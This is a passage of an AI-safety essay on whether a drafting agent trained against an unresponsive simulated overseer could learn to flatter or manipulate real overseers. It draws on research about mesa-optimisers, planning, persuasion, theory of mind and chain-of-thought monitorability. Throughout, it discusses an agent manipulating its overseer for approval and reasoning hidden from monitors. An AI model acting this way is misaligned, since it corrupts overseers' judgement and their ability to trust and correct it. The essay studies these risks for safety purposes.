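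Much of the apparent conflict with Carlsmith arises because Bengio and colleagues consider all networks with a given loss, few of which pursue anything, while Carlsmith considers systems that already pursue goals and understand their situation. Another comment under Belrose and Pope's essay makes the same point about deception, arguing that most networks can't deceive effectively, but that anyone asking about very capable systems has already assumed that training overcame this. The more a policy's training rewards general goal-seeking, the less reassuring it is that goal-seeking is rare among networks in general.

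Belrose and Pope's reply is also weaker for a policy that meets responsive people for the first time. The new addition problems were much like those in training, but an overseer whose mind can change differs from every overseer in training. One commenter defended their optimism by citing the easy fix for CoinRun, but that kind of fix isn't possible when the training overseer is unresponsive.

Carlsmith offers a consideration on the other side that does not depend on counting. A schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether it should stop cooperating yet, and in training this uses effort without improving its score. A drafting agent that kept checking whether its overseer could be swayed would also waste effort, because in training the overseer never could be. Training should tend to remove the habit, and developers could add to the pressure by giving the policy less time to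 think. The pressure would be weak, however, if the check needed hardly any extra reasoning, as it might in a policy that already predicts how its overseer will judge each draft.

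## Internal planning: acting on a better model of people than the training used

A developer who trains a policy on an unresponsive overseer controls how people behave in training, but not all the information about people in the policy's network. A policy built from a language model has already learned about persuasion from its original training text. If the policy chooses its actions by planning, it could plan using that knowledge instead of the rules that governed the modelled overseer.

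*Internal planning* is computation inside a trained network that represents future actions and their effects and uses them to choose the next action. The argument that it could bring manipulation back has three premises:

1. The policy plans internally.
2. Its plans draw on its own knowledge of people, not on the rules of the training model.
3. Its goal depends on what people do.

If all three are true, then among people who respond, the policy will plan to influence them whenever that serves its goal. This influence need not be manipulative. A planner that predicts its overseer's reactions may find that a clear explanation works best, or that the risk of discovery outweighs the benefit of flattery. It will manipulate only if it predicts that manipulation will serve its goal better than honest persuasion, and only if no aversion to manipulation outweighs the gain.

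Holtman's counterfactual planner avoids the problem by design, but an ordinary trained policy has no such restriction built in.

### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea behind this argument. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible network weights. Like the bottle cap, most networks it finds do no searching of their own, but training could also find one that does.

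Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The *base objective* is the score that training uses to choose between networks, and the *mesa-objective* is the score that the network uses to choose between actions. In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may search for red things instead of doors, and would then walk past a blue door to reach a red object. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation in which the agent's search uses a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective.

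They also point out that the base objective stops affecting the network's outputs once training ends. This applies to a path-specific objective too.

Hubinger and colleagues focus mainly on networks with the wrong objective. After training on an unresponsive overseer, a network could also cause trouble because it knows more about people than the training model captured. Suppose the network seeks approval, which its training score rewarded. In the modelled world, its best plan is to write a plain draft, but if it plans using its own predictions about people, the best plan may be to write a flattering one.

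The 2019 paper offers this mechanism as a possibility. It says the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood, and a footnote adds that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to have a coherent objective.

### Plans inside a puzzle-playing agent

There is now direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a planner without anyone building one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works. Its network processes the board three times before each move.

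The researchers first looked for signs of a plan with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of this information about its future moves.

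The probes' readings joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, the agent appeared to extend several of these routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels it started with a route that looked promising, then replaced it on finding that it was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the readings predicted its later actions more accurately, which suggests that it used the extra time to improve its plan.

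A network can contain information that it never uses, so the last step was to change the plan and see whether behaviour changed too. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. These are the results for the network's last layer:

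| Route that the researchers changed | Success with patterns from trained probes | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent also formed plans in levels unlike those in its training, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared during play. A learned planner can therefore adapt to conditions that were not in its training, which a policy would have to do to exploit a responsive overseer.

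But the Sokoban agent learned everything it knew from its training, and boxes moved by the same rules in every level. The experiment supports the premise that policies can learn to plan, but it doesn't show whether they would plan with knowledge that conflicts with their training environment. Bush and colleagues also found planning in a second type of network and a second game, though they leave open whether a typical agent learns to plan in a typical environment.

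### Planning in language models

The evidence for hidden planning in language models is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that many earlier studies were too lenient because they counted any readable information about future words as a plan. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, even though its future output is predictable. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that researchers can detect from information that a model uses.

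Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (*backward planning*).

The researchers tested this on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant", so it needs to have planned the noun already. The smallest models always chose "a", whereas the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. When the researchers switched off the internal features for the planned noun, the probability of "an" fell. When they amplified those features fivefold where a model had failed, the probability rose sharply.

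Longer plans were rare. The researchers also had the models complete rhyming couplets, and changed the features that represented the rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but they did not choose the earlier words to lead to it, since those words fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" in advance and composed a line that led to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, solved the same rhyming task by improvising. Good performance on a task that seems to need planning is therefore weak evidence that a model planned.

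These models are small by current standards, and hidden reasoning has advanced quickly. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this has the capacity for more hidden reasoning than a choice between "a" and "an" requires, though solving a mathematics problem is different from planning to influence someone.

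Hanna and Ameisen also found that a model might plan for one kind of task and not for another, depending on its size and on how common and important the task was in training. So a drafting policy might plan the structure of a proposal without planning around the overseer's reaction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may increase the pressure to plan, because the model's earlier choices then affect how well it does. With an unresponsive overseer, that pressure would apply only to planning about the proposal's merits.

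However, a language-model agent can also plan outside its hidden computation, by writing out its reasoning before it acts. A written plan to win someone over would support the argument just as well as a hidden one. An agent that handles long projects will probably plan in some way, but it is an open question whether its plans include the overseer's reactions.

### What the world-model theorems prove

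Two theorems seem to support the premise that a planner will use its own knowledge of people. Both show that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its environment works.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that faces one decision task under many changes to its environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise in the new conditions. Its *regret* is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, the choices of an agent with zero regret under every change in a large set contain enough information to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its score. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

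The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a drug that cures some diseases and has side effects. To treat these patients well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the drug affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision changes. If we told the doctor that a growing share of patients had received the drug, we could learn something about how strong the drug's effect was from the share at which the doctor switched treatments.

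Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. Each goal can require up to n steps in sequence, and the agent's chance of success is never below the best possible chance by more than a fraction δ. They prove that anyone with access to the agent's policy could use it to estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

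√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. In a simplified example, a compliment works 90% of the time, and the agent must choose between "it works more than eight times out of ten" and "it works at most eight times". A competent agent pursues the first, which has a probability of about 0.74. If we replace eight with nine in both goals, it should switch to "at most nine times", which has a probability of about 0.65. We can infer the compliment's success rate from the point at which the agent switches.

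Longer goals give a more accurate estimate. With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.15 for goals of 10 steps and 0.045 for goals of 100 steps. Rare events are harder to estimate. If P is 0.001, the maximum error at 100 steps is nearly five times P, so even a capable agent may know little about a form of persuasion that hardly ever works.

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
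|---|---|---|
| What the agent does well | One decision task under many changes to the environment | Many goals with several steps in one environment |
| What it must have learned | The causal relations that affect its score | How likely each action is to lead to each result |
| Main restrictions | The agent's decision cannot affect the environment variables that determine its score | The agent sees the full state of the environment, whose rules never change |

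These restrictions matter because an overseer's mood is hidden and people change. Richens and Everitt also exclude actions that change the environment, which is how manipulation works, although they expect their result to extend to such cases. Later work by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, allows the agent's actions to affect its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers environments that the agent sees only in part.

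A more basic difficulty is that the theorems assume competence and derive knowledge from it. A policy that did well on many long tasks in training would have to encode how the *training* world works, and in that world flattery has no effect. We could conclude that it also encodes how real overseers respond only if we assumed that it was already good at steering them, which is part of what the argument is meant to show.

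Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows a policy encodes a world model, but doesn't show that the agent plans with it. They also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model. An agent that writes one-page drafts for immediate judgement is close to that case.

The theorems support the claim that if a policy can reliably steer responsive people through long sequences of steps, it must have a fairly accurate model of how they respond. The theorems don't show where that model came from, but it can't have come from training on an unresponsive overseer.

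### Learning that people do not respond

That training could even teach the opposite. A planner that predicts that flattery will work adds flattery, and each time it loses 0.05. Training therefore rewards a planner for predicting that people do not respond. If the policy believes this about everyone, the premise about its knowledge of people is false, and it will not plan to influence real overseers until something corrects it. ("Belief" here means only a prediction that the policy's plans use.)

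This counter-argument is strong for a network that starts with random weights and meets only unresponsive people. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. In their example of a prediction task, the data record how often two variables occur together, which generally isn't enough to determine which one causes the other. Similarly, the network could not learn how a responsive overseer reacts from any amount of experience with unresponsive ones.

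But developers usually start from a language model, which has other evidence about people. It may learn that people do not respond in settings that look like its training, but not that this is true elsewhere.

The drafting example shows how little training has to change in the planner. Let p be the planner's estimate of the probability that it can sway an overseer. With the same payoffs as before, the planner expects persuasion to add 0.30p − 0.05, so it persuades if p is above one in six. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0.9 for everyone. Training penalises persuasion until the estimate falls below one in six for the overseers it meets. After that, the reward doesn't favour further change.

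| What the planner has learned | Expected gain from persuading in training | Expected gain from persuading a real overseer | Behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 for everyone | −0.02 | −0.02 | Plain drafts |
| p = 0.1 in settings like training, 0.9 elsewhere | −0.02 | 0.22 | Persuades |

Both planners earn 0.60 in training, so the reward does not favour either, but other features of training might. A model that stopped expecting anyone to respond to persuasion would get worse at predicting ordinary conversation. Mixing in other training data or penalising the policy for moving away from the base model would therefore favour a narrower change, in which the model stops expecting only the simulated overseer to respond. This narrower belief is also accurate, because real people do respond to persuasion and the simulated overseer doesn't.

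A developer could make the simulated overseer's messages look like those of real staff. The low estimate might then apply to real overseers too, at least at first. But a person who never reacts to anything is unusual, and the better a policy predicts people, the more easily it could tell such an overseer from a real one. Whether it would then change its behaviour depends partly on what it keeps track of during deployment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that in the earlier theorems the agent is given its task or setting, and studies agents that have to infer this from their own history.

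Training could also leave the policy's knowledge of people intact but teach the policy to plan without using it. The policy might stop checking whether an overseer can be swayed, since doing so is wasted effort in training. It could then explain how flattery works if asked, yet never use that knowledge when it drafts. The premise would be false for that policy, even though it knows a great deal about people.

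I know of no experiment that has tested which of these outcomes is most common. A pretrained policy seems at least as likely to hold the narrow belief as the general one, so the counter-argument is a poor basis for a safety guarantee.

### A goal about quality or a goal about approval

A planner with perfect knowledge of people has no reason to influence them if its goal doesn't depend on what they do. Consider four goals that the drafting agent might have learned, and how a planner would pursue each one when its overseer can be swayed:

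| Goal | Good proposal that a tired overseer may reject | Poor proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Write a good proposal | Submits it plainly | Improves it |
| Meet the standards the overseer had before reading any drafts | Submits it plainly | Improves it |
| Get good proposals adopted | Adds persuasion | Improves it |
| Get approval by whatever works | Adds persuasion | Adds persuasion if that costs less than improving it |

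The goal of meeting the overseer's original standards is closest to what the unresponsive model rewards. It refers to a person's judgement, but one the agent cannot change. If training reliably produced this goal, the planning argument would fail even for a policy that understood people very well.

Developers can't directly reward a proposal's quality. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the example of a system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but none of sunshine, so they can't check its answers about sunshine or directly reward the correct ones. A proposal's quality may also remain unknown until the project is finished, so developers have to score the proposal by someone's modelled judgement.

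Suppose the weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. A capable system that knows about the fault will stop answering "no wind" by default if the developers check its answers against a different station, but will keep giving that answer if they check against the jammed gauge. An overseer won over by flattery is like the jammed gauge. Their approval becomes less informative to a planner that pursues quality, but a planner that pursues approval has succeeded.

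The distinction gets harder to maintain as tasks get longer. An agent whose job ends when it submits a proposal can have a goal purely about the proposal, but an agent that must complete a project needs people to release money, lend staff and accept delays. Even if it doesn't value approval, its goal depends on their decisions, so influencing them is useful to it. The project it persuades people to support may also be a good one, which would make the problem harder to notice. The third premise is therefore most plausible for agents with long tasks, which are also the most likely to plan.

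### What written reasoning can show

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, reasoning that comes before an answer or action. If a drafting agent writes there that its overseer sounds tired and will probably accept a flattering summary, a person or a monitoring program can catch the plan before the draft goes out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of monitoring as a promising addition to other safety methods, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

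Written reasoning could also help distinguish planners that earn the same rewards in training. A policy that wrote "this reviewer never reacts, so there is no point in flattering her" during training would reveal a narrow belief about that reviewer and a goal that did not rule out flattery. A policy that never mentioned flattery would be harder to interpret, because it might not have considered it or might not have written the thought down.

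Good work also requires thinking about the reader. "She will want to see the budget first" is a prediction about an overseer's reaction, and acting on it is usually helpful. A monitor therefore has to judge whether the planned influence would inform the overseer's reasoning or bypass it, which may not be clear from a short note.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to its plans. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to control what their reasoning showed. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. It also found that models that predict text better before any such training can solve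 more problems without written reasoning. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* concluded that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The abstract of the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

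These trends matter most for small acts of manipulation. A months-long campaign would probably leave some written trace, because the agent has to keep track of what it has tried. But deciding to add one flattering sentence takes so little reasoning that a model could do it without writing any of that reasoning down.

A developer could instead look inside the network, following the steps Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban. The developer would use probes to look for a prediction of how the overseer will feel after reading a draft, then alter that prediction and see whether the draft changed. If it did, the policy would be planning with a model of the overseer's reactions, as the second premise requires. This would be much harder than finding a route on an eight-by-eight grid. Hanna and Ameisen note that such work is still rare on open models with more than 8 billion parameters, and that few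 researchers have tried to trace a broad choice, such as a model's choice to make a particular suggestion, back to its internal causes.

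## Persuasion and theory of mind: skills the policy already has

A policy built from a language model learns about people from its original training text, and it can learn more from later training in conversation. How much it influences people with this knowledge depends on how well it can persuade and on what leads it to try.

A policy *has the skill* of persuasion if it can produce messages that change people's minds. *Prompted use* is persuasion in response to an instruction, such as "convince this reviewer", and *unprompted use* is persuasion that nobody asked for. The worry about the drafting agent mostly concerns unprompted use, but most experiments measure prompted use because telling a model to persuade is the simplest way to test its skill.

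### What models can do when told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model had instructions to move them towards a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted average opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

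Pretraining probably supplies much of the skill. The researchers gave several open models the same training in ordinary conversation and none in persuasion. One of them, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, still shifted opinion by about 6 points. Pretraining was the main difference between these models, and each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added about 1.8 points to the shift.

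Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second network to predict how far each reply would move a listener. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for the open models without changing the persuading model's weights. The model could already write more persuasive replies than it usually did, and the second network only selected them.

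The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Instructing them to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Personalising the messages added less than half a point on average. A policy can therefore be persuasive with very little information about the person it is talking to.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The effects on opinion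 faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

These experiments measure persuasion in general, including much that nobody would call manipulation. An agent that changes an overseer's mind with an accurate fact has done its job. But in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. An agent that argues by making many claims can therefore use much the same skill to mislead an overseer as to inform one.

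The opinion figures are also a poor guide to how many extra approvals an agent could win, because approving a proposal is an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour across 15 combinations of model and conversation type.

Persuasion also depends on having a chance to raise the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a natural opportunity arose. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

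The hidden campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation shifted them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the first shift was too small to distinguish from zero. Only 60% of the people in the hidden campaign had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap, because if the entire effect had fallen on that 60%, it would still have been about 0.06 standard deviations. The assistant could also raise the subject only in passing, which is much weaker than a conversation devoted to it.

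The drafting agent has many opportunities to persuade its overseer, who reads every proposal and expects the agent to make a case for it. In the earlier example, persuasion benefits the agent if it raises the probability of approval by more than 5 percentage points. A gain of 21 points would raise the agent's payoff from 0.60 to 0.76, whereas a gain of 1 point would lower it to 0.56. These figures are only illustrative, since a professional reviewer may be harder to persuade than a survey participant, but they suggest that an agent's position can matter as much as its skill at persuasion.

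### What models do without instructions

Akbulut and colleagues always gave Gemini 3 Pro a side to argue, so their experiments don't show what the model does without a goal. Across 10,101 participants, the model was most effective on investment choices and least effective on health choices. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while attempts to make people doubt their environment were correlated with more change in belief. These correlations are exploratory, so they don't establish that either tactic caused the difference.

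Models influence people even without instructions to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most participants discussed policy proposals, and a control group discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The shifts were modest compared with those in studies that told models to persuade.

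To judge whether this influence was desirable, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Across the 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after talking to a model as they did in the polls, while the control group showed no such pattern. This is somewhat reassuring about unprompted influence on policy questions. The researchers caution that a similar result does not imply a similar mechanism, and a model could in principle produce the same average shift by less legitimate means.

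*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same topics. But its list of techniques includes encouragement and logical argument, the second of which appeared in 69% of the models' replies. Threats and time pressure, which some of the human comments contained, were rare or absent in the models' replies. The study did not measure effects on people. Almost any helpful answer contains something that a broad definition would count as persuasion, so a developer can't detect manipulation by the drafting agent by looking for persuasive techniques.

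In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran a narrower test that measured attempts to persuade. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and they recorded how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model argued for the claim without being told to. They then fine-tuned the model on persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing all deliberately deceptive arguments.

| Kind of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | Attempts after |
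|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining control, such as ignoring legal limits on AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial positions | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The model became more willing to argue for conspiracy theories, although its new training data contained only honest arguments on benign subjects. This was one small model, so the percentages may not hold for others. But the result shows that training on harmless data can make a model tend to persuade without being asked.

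In contrast, when Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on especially persuasive conversations, the models did not become significantly more persuasive. The two experiments used different models and measures, but together they suggest that training can change how often a model tries to persuade without much changing how well it does so. A developer who checks only whether a policy has become more persuasive could miss a change in how often it tries.

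### Acting on what someone else believes

*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what another person believes and wants, and to predict what they will do. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and doesn't see someone move it to a box. Predicting that she will look in the basket requires tracking her false belief, or at least knowing that people look for things where they last saw them.

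*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models such as GPT-4 pass theory-of-mind tests but sometimes fail altered versions. Many of the errors come from gaps in the models' physical knowledge, such as what someone can see through a transparent bag, rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes harder tests on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly above chance. Fine-tuning on suitable examples raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so training can supply at least some of what the models lacked.

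Predicting where Sally will look is different from changing her mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested *planning theory of mind*, the ability to use an understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to decide how to influence them. A persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target didn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. Revealing two of these four would win the target over, but revealing all four would lead it to choose a different proposal, so the persuader had to work out which facts to withhold.

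In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the "hidden" version, it had to ask or infer. Guessing rarely works in this game. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of revealing both helpful facts and neither harmful one is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that both helpful facts then appear among the rest. The result is highest at six facts, where it is about 7.5%.

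The first target was a program with fixed values. It answered questions truthfully, gave no other information, and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its own values. Later targets were people, who first played a role with assigned values and then, in a later version, used their own. The persuaders were either human participants or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025.

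| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed values | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance unless it could see the target's values and knowledge. It did far better against people, even though it asked about the target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game in the hidden games with assigned values. In those games, it also disclosed more than twice as many facts as the human persuaders did. Each cell in the last row covers only 18 to 57 games, so the exact percentages there are uncertain.

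Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen if given the same facts as the people in those hidden games. It would have sided with o3 in only 2% of the games, while the people did so in 51%. Not all of this gap reflects dubious influence. The program kept its original choice whenever two proposals looked equally good, while a person might reasonably give way, and the people almost never made a worse choice than the program would have. But o3 clearly had ways of succeeding with people that did not work on the program.

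Failure to persuade a fixed model of a person is weak evidence that a policy would fail to persuade real people. The program could learn facts, but its values were fixed, like the standards of an unresponsive overseer. A developer who saw only the hidden games against the program would have concluded that o3 was almost incapable of persuasion.

The 6% figure also shouldn't reassure anyone about current models, because o3 is now an old model. The weakness did persist through at least one round of progress, since *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) had already found it in o1-preview. The skill may also extend beyond conversation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can induce beliefs through planning and action. A drafting agent could do this by arranging for its overseer to see the most flattering test results first.

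### From skill to use

A policy built from a current language model can probably persuade its overseer, but it will use that skill only if something triggers it, such as a goal that persuasion would serve, a habit, or an instruction in the prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with candidate replies shows that a goal has to add little more than a way of choosing among drafts the policy can already write. A policy whose goal was approval could write several drafts and submit the one it expected the overseer to like best, which might not be the one it would choose if its goal were to write a good proposal. But the experiment probably overstates how well a policy could make this choice by itself, because the network that ranked the replies was trained on more than 56,000 conversations with real people. A policy fresh from training on an unresponsive overseer would have to rely on its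 own predictions.

The drafting agent could pitch its proposals to real overseers out of habit, without having their approval as a goal. If a developer first trained it as a sales assistant, its sales habits could survive the training on an unresponsive overseer.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates of manipulation varied widely between prompts and scenarios, and that the highest rates required explicitly permissive instructions, which deployed systems don't usually have. The ranking of models also changed from task to task. A developer therefore can't treat a policy's good record on one task as evidence of how it will behave on another.

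*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) sets out prompts that could help separate these causes. Different versions give a customer-service assistant no sales objective, an open one or one it must hide. A further version offers the assistant 100 points if the customer makes the desired choice, and tells it to consider what the customer "believes, wants and fears". Comparing the assistant's behaviour across these versions would show whether a goal alone leads to manipulation or whether the assistant also needs such encouragement.

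Operators can write prompts like these without intending any manipulation. "Get this approved by Friday" gives the drafting agent a goal that depends on the overseer, whatever goal it learned in training. If the agent refrains from manipulation only because it lacks such a goal, one careless sentence in its instructions could end that restraint.

### Understanding people as a safeguard

Theory of mind could also make a policy safer. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls it "dual-use" because an AI system needs it for many forms of manipulation and deception, but it also helps the system understand people's goals and values.

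An agent can deliberately avoid influencing its overseer improperly only if it can predict the overseer's reactions. In the earlier example, an overseer warms to a proposal that mentions her home town. An agent that understood people poorly would just record her approval, but a more perceptive one could notice that her enthusiasm had nothing to do with the proposal's merits and point out its main weakness before she signed. The listeners who failed to notice false claims show that overseers can't always catch such problems themselves.

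But the agent would also need a reason to use its understanding that way, because a perceptive agent that wanted approval would keep quiet about the weakness. An aversion to manipulation would be one such reason, though training on an unresponsive overseer does not teach it.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses the aim of preserving people's autonomy, so that they reach conclusions they would endorse as their own. A model pursuing this aim may have to estimate what a person would want on reflection. If the estimate is poor and the model steers the person towards it, the result could be a subtler form of manipulation, even though the aim was to protect them. It is safer for the drafting agent to disclose a relevant weakness and leave the decision to the overseer than to decide what she would think if she were less sentimental.

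### Could developers remove the skill?

Developers could try to remove persuasive skill by filtering persuasive writing out of the pretraining text or by further training afterwards. Filtering out advertisements might reduce some crude tactics. But the most effective method in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was to supply many relevant facts, and no filter could remove that ability without also removing the ability to explain things.

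Knowledge of other minds is just as hard to isolate, because an agent also needs it to write for its reader. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that language models' theory of mind is functionally integrated with their *pragmatic reasoning*, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If so, damaging one could damage the other. An agent might then take "this could use another look" as a casual remark when the overseer meant to reject the draft.

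A less drastic option is to limit how the policy can use the skill. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI persuader write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, to match the pace of human debaters. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. A drawback was that participants' ratings of how much they had learned also fell, by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Even at human speed, the AI was as persuasive as elite debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool.

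## In-context learning: finding out during deployment that people respond

A policy trained on an unresponsive overseer may start deployment expecting that nobody can be swayed. Its weights stay fixed after deployment, but its expectations can still change, because a language model computes each output from its whole input, which grows as it works. The input contains the conversation so far, any notes saved from earlier sessions, and whatever its tools return, such as a log of past approvals.

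*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how this in-context learning can work. A network trained on many different tasks learns a general rule for working out, from a few examples, which task it now faces. It applies the rule to new inputs without further training. How much it can infer from a few examples depends on the mix of training tasks.

The drafting agent could infer in context that an overseer responds to persuasion, perhaps from a single remark such as "your note about my team's late nights won me over". It could also learn which phrasing works on her, though this usually takes repeated trials.

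### The updating calculation

Suppose the policy initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to its overseer being responsive. As before, a responsive overseer approves a persuasive draft with probability 0.90 and an unresponsive one with probability 0.60. By Bayes' rule, each approval multiplies the odds that she is responsive by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. With the payoffs used throughout, persuading raises the expected payoff once the probability exceeds one in six.

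| Persuasive drafts approved in a row | Odds | Probability that she is responsive | Expected gain from persuading next time |
|---|---|---|---|
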